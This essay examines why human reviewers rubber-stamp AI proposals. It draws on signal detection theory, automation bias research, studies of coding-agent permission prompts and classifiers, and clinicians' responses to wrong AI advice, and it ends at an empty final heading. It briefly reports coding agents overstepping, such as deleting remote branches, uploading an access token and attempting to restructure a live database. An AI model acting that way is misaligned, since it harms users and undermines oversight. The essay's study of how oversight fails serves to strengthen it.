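# Rubber-stamping in approval gates: how AI proposals shape what human reviewers decide

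## What is an approval gate, and what makes approval a rubber stamp?

An approval gate is a step at which an AI system's proposal takes effect only if a person accepts it. That person, the reviewer, can also change or reject the proposal, which may be a diagnosis, a label for a social media post, a computer command or a plan for a piece of work. Such gates are a common safeguard against AI mistakes. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and the makers of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) build in pauses where the user must agree before the agent continues. Whether a gate prevents harm depends on what the reviewer does when a proposal is bad. Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal when you would have approved it even if it were bad, and a gate where this happens gives about as much protection as having no gate.

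*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a hospital patient who may be bleeding inside the skull and has a CT scan of the head. An AI tool analyses the scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist then reviews the images with the marked regions and the score. She can accept the finding, which then goes into her report for the treating doctors to act on. She can edit it, for instance by correcting the extent of the bleed. Or she can reject it and report that the scan shows no haemorrhage. A wrong decision can mean a missed bleed and a delayed diagnosis, or a medical intervention that the patient never needed.

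Many approval gates limit what the reviewer can see or change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of gate in Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents. One asks for a plain confirmation, and the other, called "return of control", lets the person change an action's parameters or add context before it runs. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot spot an error in the details of a single command. If the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the survey counts the exchange as notification, because the person has nothing left to control.

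### A test that no single approval can pass or fail

Suppose the radiologist accepts a flagged bleed, and the patient does have one. Whether she rubber-stamped the case depends on what she would have done if the tool had flagged a harmless calcification in the same place with the same score. If she would have accepted that too, her approval was a rubber stamp, even though this patient got the right treatment. The definition is counterfactual because it concerns a proposal she did not see, so nobody can tell from one correct approval whether it was a rubber stamp. The evidence has to come from how a reviewer treats many proposals, some of them bad.

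The definition also leaves out effort, because a reviewer may spend ten minutes on a proposal and still be unable to tell whether it is good. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes delivered work with a silent defect, one with no visible sign. The study recorded participants' actions, gaze and physiological signals, as well as their own accounts. Participants were often highly confident when they missed silent defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it. Their approval carried little information about silent defects, even though they had put effort into the review. It therefore makes sense to ask which kinds of bad proposals a reviewer would refuse, since a reviewer who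 catches every visible failure may still approve any error that looks plausible.

### Why the approval rate does not help

The approval rate, the share of all proposals that reviewers accept, is the easiest number to collect at a gate. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 proposals are bad. One reviewer rejects exactly those 30. Another pays no attention and rejects 30 at random. Since 3% of the proposals are bad, about one of the 30 she rejects will be bad. Both reviewers approve 97%, a rate that has also been recorded for people supervising coding agents.

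| | Exact reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposal, rejected (a catch) | 30 | about 1 |
| Bad proposal, accepted (a miss) | 0 | about 29 |
| Good proposal, rejected (a false rejection) | 0 | about 29 |
| Good proposal, accepted | 970 | about 941 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 3% |

Every decision at a gate falls into one of the table's first four rows (an edit that repairs a bad proposal counts as a catch). The catch rate is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of good proposals that she rejects. If b is the share of proposals that are bad, then

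approval rate = 1 − [b × catch rate + (1 − b) × false rejection rate].

The people running a gate rarely know b (the share of proposals that are bad) either, so this one equation has three unknowns. If b is 3%, an approval rate of 97% is consistent with any catch rate from zero to 100%. For example, out of 1,000 proposals, a reviewer who catches 15 of the 30 bad ones and wrongly rejects 15 good ones approves 97%.

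The approval rate becomes useful once someone knows roughly how many proposals are bad. If 100 of 1,000 proposals were bad, a reviewer who approved 97% rejected only 30, and so approved at least 70 bad ones. Estimating the number of bad proposals and measuring the reviewer's catch rate both require an independent check on the proposals, which is why some researchers plant known errors in the queue.

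### Telling good from bad, and being willing to say no

A catch rate can also mislead on its own, because a reviewer can catch every bad proposal by rejecting everything, without distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. The catch rate and the false rejection rate have to be read together. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how people detect faint signals, offers a standard way to do this.

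The theory starts from the idea that each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks. Bad proposals look more suspicious on average, but the impressions are noisy. Some bad proposals look fine and some good ones look odd. Plotted along a line from "looks fine" to "looks wrong", the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for good proposals and one for bad. The reviewer sets a threshold somewhere on that line and rejects whatever lies beyond it. Two quantities then describe her behaviour:

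d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two bell curves, and it measures how well the reviewer tells good proposals from bad. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It measures how willing she is to reject proposals, however well she can tell them apart. She is reluctant to reject when c is positive and quick to reject when it is negative.

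Consider three reviewers with the same eye for errors, each with a d′ of 2, facing the same 1,000 proposals:

- At c = 0, the reviewer catches 84% of the bad proposals (25 of 30) and wrongly rejects 16% of the good ones, about 155. She approves 82%.
- At c = +1, the reviewer catches half of the bad ones and wrongly rejects only about 22 good ones. She approves 96%.
- At c = −1, the reviewer catches 98% of the bad ones and turns away half of the good ones. She approves 49%.

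Their approval rates differ by 47 percentage points, even though their ability is the same. The random reviewer from the table has a catch rate equal to her false rejection rate, so her d′ is zero, with a c of about 1.9. This is pure rubber-stamping, because her chance of approving a proposal is the same whether it is good or bad. She still rejects 30 proposals, so occasional rejections in a log are not proof of scrutiny. Most real reviewers have a d′ between zero and a high value, so rubber-stamping is a matter of degree.

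In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed this framework for people who oversee AI and extended it from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. Someone must first choose a standard of unfairness, because without one there is no fact about which proposals are bad and so nothing to compute. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used the theory. Participants confirmed or rejected information that an AI had extracted, and the experiments measured how the design of that information changed their detection of errors.

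The distinction between d′ and the threshold matters when improving a gate. A warning to be more careful may only move the threshold, so that the reviewer catches more bad work but also rejects more good work. Showing better evidence on the screen could raise d′. In this simple form, the formulas assume that both bell curves have the same width. They also fail at rates of exactly 0% or 100%, where z is infinite, as happens with the exact reviewer in the table. The usual correction is to count zero errors as half an error, which gives her a d′ of about 5.4.

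### Automation bias

Low sensitivity has several causes. Researchers most often discuss automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The idea comes from aviation. By the 1990s flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and diagnosing malfunctions, and psychologists working with NASA wanted to know what pilots did when the computer was wrong. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported on pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays, who flew simulated scenarios that included such computer failures. They used the term "automation bias" for the errors this tendency causes.

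It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a radiologist confirms a bleed that is not there. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out, as when the radiologist overlooks a real bleed that the tool left unmarked. Approval gates mainly guard against commission errors, because a problem that the AI never flags produces no proposal and so may never reach a reviewer.

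*Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment that shows both errors. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

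Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 without it, so the help on ordinary events outweighed the new errors. People evidently rely on a system even when they underrate it, since the students guessed on average that the aid announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. Some had a second crew member to help with the monitoring, and some were trained that they must verify each instruction. None of this reduced either kind of error. Training that explained automation bias and its two errors lowered commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the normal training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors. The participants were students using a joystick,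 not professionals with a licence at stake, so the exact rates will not carry over to hospitals or software firms. The null results are still a problem for gate designers, since a reminder to check and a second reviewer are what many organisations would try first.

### What automation bias is not

Automation bias is different from anchoring, the pull of a first-seen answer on a later judgement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list the two separately. Under automation bias, people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Under anchoring, they are more likely to agree with the AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A colleague's guess or a number on a slip of paper could also cause anchoring, because the effect depends on order. Automation bias depends on the suggestion coming from a machine and on the reviewer relying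 on it instead of checking. At most gates, both biases make reviewers more likely to accept the proposal, because it comes from a machine and they see it first. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, found research that links the two.

Fatigue is a separate problem, and it grows with the number of requests. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a person is primed to keep clicking by the three-hundredth routine approval, while someone asked only five times reads each request carefully. The paper concludes that sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe. Fatigue cannot explain Skitka's omission errors, though, because the students without the aid flew for just as long and missed almost nothing. Complacency, a related idea, means paying less attention to the automation when other tasks compete for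 it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reports that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. Romeo and Conti treat complacency and automation bias as one thing for simplicity, and acknowledge that researchers disagree about this.

The hardest distinction to draw is between automation bias and reasonable trust in a system that is usually right. For the earlier reviewer with a d′ of 2 and 30 bad proposals in 1,000, good proposals outnumber bad ones by 32 to 1. If a miss and a false rejection do equal harm, she should reject only when her impression favours "bad" by more than 32 to 1, which puts her best threshold at a c of about 1.7. She then catches about 7 of the 30 bad proposals, wrongly rejects about 3 good ones, and approves 99% of the total. This looks like rubber-stamping from outside, but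 her decisions depend on the proposals, and no other threshold would give her fewer total errors. If a miss does 32 times as much harm as a false rejection, as it might with a command that deletes a company's records, the best threshold moves to c = 0 and she should catch 25 of the 30. A high approval rate can therefore be sensible at one gate and reckless at another, even with the same AI and reviewer.

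Romeo and Conti call reliance appropriate when people rely on automation that gives accurate information and don't rely on it when it is wrong. A reviewer can only aim for this, because she doesn't know beforehand whether the automation is right, but she can check the evidence available to her. Skitka's students had gauges on the same screen that were always right, and many followed the aid anyway. Following it is hard to defend as trust, although checking the gauges did take attention away from the joystick.

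### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also fail when they reject proposals by reflex. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of automation use distinguished misuse, which is over-reliance, from disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, which result when designers ignore how rare the condition is. Suppose one head scan in 100 shows a bleed, and a tool flags every bleed along with 5% of the healthy scans. About five of every six flags will then be wrong. A radiologist who learns to dismiss them will sooner or later dismiss a real bleed, and if she rejects by reflex, her decisions carry as little information as those of someone who approves by reflex.

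Researchers also call this algorithm aversion. Romeo and Conti report that people who see a system err early on may keep distrusting it after it has improved, particularly if they know the subject well. Disuse is harder to notice than misuse, because rejecting a good proposal often leads only to some lost time or a slightly worse decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases that suggests how much help can go unused. Physicians with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, scored 76%, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. It is unclear from the scores whether the physicians rejected good answers or never got the model to produce them.

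## Do people catch dangerous actions when an AI agent asks for permission?

Coding agents are AI agents that read files, edit code and run commands on a developer's computer. A bad command can do harm that never appears in the finished code. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, according to the company's 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The permission prompt shows the user the proposed command. The user can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and click "don't ask again", which lets later commands of that kind run without asking.

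Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents overstepped. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to restructure a live database. A permission prompt is meant to let someone stop actions like these.

Users who tire of the prompts can write rules that approve some commands in advance, or switch to a "bypass" mode that skips the prompts. Since August 2026, the default for most individual and team plans has been auto mode. In this mode, a classifier (a second AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command) blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for, and lets the rest run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change and supported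 it with data from everyday use and a controlled test.

### What users approve and what they send back

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though an earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many people are approving by reflex. We can't tell whether they are without an estimate of how many prompts are dangerous. If only one in 1,000 were, nearly all refusals would be for reasons other than danger.

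The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see, and many actions never reach a reviewer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript script. A script can do almost anything, so Anthropic treats such a rule as close to approving every command.

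In plan mode, Claude Code studies a task and writes a plan before it edits any code. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more.

People may well catch dangerous actions, but they often reject plans for other reasons. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* lists three ways to approve a plan and an option to keep planning. A user who likes most of a plan but wants one step changed would choose to keep planning, and that would presumably count toward the 39% rejection rate. If users eventually approve every plan, that rate means about two rejections for every three approvals, which is what ordinary back-and-forth over a draft would produce.

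Developers report a similar pattern. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. People evidently do object when a proposal concerns what they want built, which they know better than anyone, but judging whether a command is safe takes a different kind of knowledge.

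### One dangerous command each

To find out how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment made for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

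Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining cells of this table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

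The testers would have added little as a second check behind the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the idea that people stop reading after enough routine approvals. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. Some of the fall could also come from testers who click quickly, since they get through more prompts. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because about five in six did so even early in a session.

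### How far the result carries

The testers were paid to do exercises on a machine that belonged to the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer might react differently to a command that would delete her own work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Some of the testers may likewise have judged, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

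Higher stakes do not reliably bring closer review either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action covered, they reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. The catch rate in real work could be well above 13.6%, but the importance of the work is not a good reason to assume so.

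A bigger gap is that Anthropic published no false rejection rate for the testers, so we can't compute d′, which measures how well they tell good proposals from bad. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is poor but better than chance. If they refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, the same rate as for dangerous ones, it would be zero. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. Combined with the 89% catch rate, that gives a d′ of about 3.9, although the two rates come from different tests and the classifier changed in between.

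*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports both rates for human reviewers. Participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8.

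The study's set-up may explain why these participants did far better than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, the recipient or the amount of money. More than a third of the actions were bad, so participants saw them often, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. The actions also varied in how objectionable they were. Thirty of the 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, while only seven let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling.

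Yan also asked another 35 people to set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Yan's data don't show why, partly because the rules determined which prompts people saw. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control, so a reviewer's sense of control is a poor guide to whether the gate is working.

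Real commands can also be harder to judge than the ones in Anthropic's test, where the danger was plain from the text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the standard command, which can be harmless or harmful depending on what the workspace contains. AI approvers that relied on the text blocked such commands both where they were dangerous and where they were safe. A person who reads every word of the prompt has the same problem, and would need to see what the command would do to the files.

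Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product whose prompts the classifier replaces, and it chose the test. The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier figures, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Employees had caught some of those 52 cases by refusing the action. In the earlier post, Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in the August post it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

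Anthropic also studied real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had something to lose, which answers part of the objection about stakes. But they had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages don't cover unflagged sessions.

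Given this evidence, people clicking through routine prompts probably don't catch most dangerous commands. But the 13.6% comes from only one set-up, and Yan's much higher figure suggests that clearer prompts and shorter sessions could make a large difference.

### What developers check and what they skip

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports, and people tend to overstate their diligence.

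Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve some type of action without close review than those who had not (70% versus 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed) were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets without close review.

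Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by listing things it must never delete, agreeing on a plan with it and splitting large tasks into small ones. Afterwards they reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never chose to read its reasoning. This was less risky because many of their tasks took the agent a minute or less. Agents now often work for hours at a time, which leaves far more to check in a final review.

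How closely the developers reviewed the agent's work depended on the job. One developer working on a large shared system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know what it did. Another was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would use for real work.

When full review was too much, the developers used four rules of thumb. They assumed the agent had done what its plan said. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries, file lists and diagrams for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these rules necessary when there is more material than anyone can read, but they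 do not settle which of the rules are safe.

Trust in passing tests looks the most doubtful. In the programming experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, every silent defect passed the automatic checks, and the instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants still fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the gain, and developers at work seldom get such prompt feedback on what they missed.

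### Does the design of agents wear reviewers down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these failures result from how companies build agents and will get worse with use. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, and keeps interrupting her for approval, so she stops paying close attention. Over months, she also does less of the underlying work herself and loses the skill she needs to spot mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system does more of the work.

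Rubber-stamping could also create a feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on signals of user approval. If those approvals come from tired people, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve without much scrutiny, which would make the next reviewer's job harder.

They propose that agents ask less often and in a more useful form. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, automated checks could handle whatever needs no judgement, and people would review only the few actions that do. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. Auto mode does part of this by removing most routine prompts, but it does nothing to maintain people's skills.

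Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the agent is still working. There is some evidence that people do adapt. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have stopped reviewing individual prompts and watched for trouble instead.

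The claim about lost skill is the least tested part of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on self-reports and on research into other uses of AI and automation, and a fall in refusals over a single session, such as Anthropic found, doesn't show what happens over months. *Looks Fine to Me* found that participants who were more skilled in the programming language fixed more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable relation to how many defects a participant fixed. If the pattern holds, catching an agent's mistakes depends on an ability that people acquire by doing the work themselves.

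## What do clinicians do when the system's advice is wrong?

Doctors should be good at catching a machine's mistakes if that depends on knowing the work, because they train for years and the systems mostly advise them on questions they also answer on their own. Hospitals had computerised advice long before language models, so researchers have tested this for some time. They usually give clinicians some wrong advice and measure how much worse the clinicians do.

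### Prescribing alerts

Much of the computerised advice clinicians see comes as prescribing alerts. When a doctor enters a prescription, a program checks it against rules about doses, drug combinations and so on, and shows a warning if a rule applies. The doctor can then drop the medicine, or override the alert and prescribe it anyway. In effect, the alert is a proposal not to prescribe, and overriding it rejects that proposal.

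Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one medicine, or one dose, that was clearly dangerous for that patient. Three scenarios had no alerts, three had an alert that correctly flagged the dangerous prescription, and in the other three the system missed the dangerous prescription and flagged a safe one. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against a standard drug reference, which they could open from the alert.

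| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prescription missed (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Safe medicine dropped (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Total prescribing errors | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Compared with no alerts, correct alerts cut total errors by 58.8%, and wrong alerts raised them by 86.6%. These totals include errors unrelated to the alerts, such as copying a dose incorrectly. There were also more scenarios with wrong alerts (356) than with no alerts (324), so errors per scenario rose by less, roughly 70%.

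Without alerts, students missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions. They missed more than three-quarters when the system flagged something else. When an alert wrongly flagged a safe medicine, they dropped it in nearly two-thirds of the scenarios. Each wrong-alert scenario contained both a false alert and a dangerous prescription that the system had missed, so some students may have dealt with the false alert and assumed that they had found the patient's only problem.

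Students overrode 8.3% of the correct alerts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. If we treat these as a false rejection rate and a catch rate, d′ is about 1.0, which means the students could tell correct alerts from wrong ones to some extent. They still followed most of the wrong alerts.

A heavy workload doesn't seem to explain this. Some scenarios contained 17 pieces of information and others only six, and the researchers interrupted some students with a dose calculation. Neither the extra information nor the interruptions measurably changed how far the wrong alerts misled the students. Inexperience is a more plausible explanation, since the students' average age was 24 and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing.

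### Mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists with a wide range of experience to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories that helps determine what happens to the patient next. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced it, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

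| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

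These figures only approximate catch rates, because the scale has several categories and a radiologist could reject the suggestion but still choose a wrong one. The radiologists also never rated the images without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 images may have been harder than others, but that would hardly explain a fall of 60 percentage points.

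A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's false finding. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and was 19 in both conditions for very experienced readers.

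AI can also mislead radiologists by leaving a cancer unmarked. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. With the AI, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When an AI fails to flag something, an approval gate usually gives the reviewer nothing to review. In screening, however, a person reads every image, and an unmarked image seems to act as a proposal that nothing is wrong.

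### Errors in ChatGPT's advice

A chatbot's diagnosis, given in fluent prose with reasons, is harder to check than a mark on an image. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial of how doctors handle such advice, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and their usual reference sources.

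Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial record, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. A summary in NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

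Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Under the scoring rules in the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing findings that supported or opposed each one, choosing a final diagnosis and proposing sensible next steps. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given altered ones averaged 73.3%. On the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

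The two averages differ by 11.6 percentage points, but the published difference is 14.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The published figure is adjusted, meaning that a statistical model was used to estimate what the gap would have been if the two groups had been alike in the other respects included in the model. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily leave one group with an advantage. The adjustment widened the gap, so the model in effect estimated that the physicians who saw errors had an advantage of about 2.4 points, which had hidden part of the harm.

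Both numbers understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they average over all six cases and the groups saw the same kind of advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three would be about 23 points before adjustment. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice would be larger still, since some never consulted ChatGPT.

Qazi and colleagues call this automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. This is a serious objection, because automation bias depends on the advice coming from a machine. Both groups in the trial received advice from GPT-4o, so it can't separate the effect of an AI's error from the effect of wrong information from any source.

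A third group could settle the question if it received identical recommendations, errors included, but believed that a human specialist had written them. If this group did as badly as the one that knew the advice came from ChatGPT, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If it did better, that would suggest that knowing the advice came from a machine made physicians' decisions worse. A fourth group, given no advice, would show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none, which the trial also couldn't measure.

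Sánchez describes a similar experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases, which supports Zwaan and colleagues. This doesn't make the approval gate any safer, since the physician accepts the bad proposal either way. But it suggests that teaching physicians about the weaknesses of AI may help less than having them practise checking advice of any kind.

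### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

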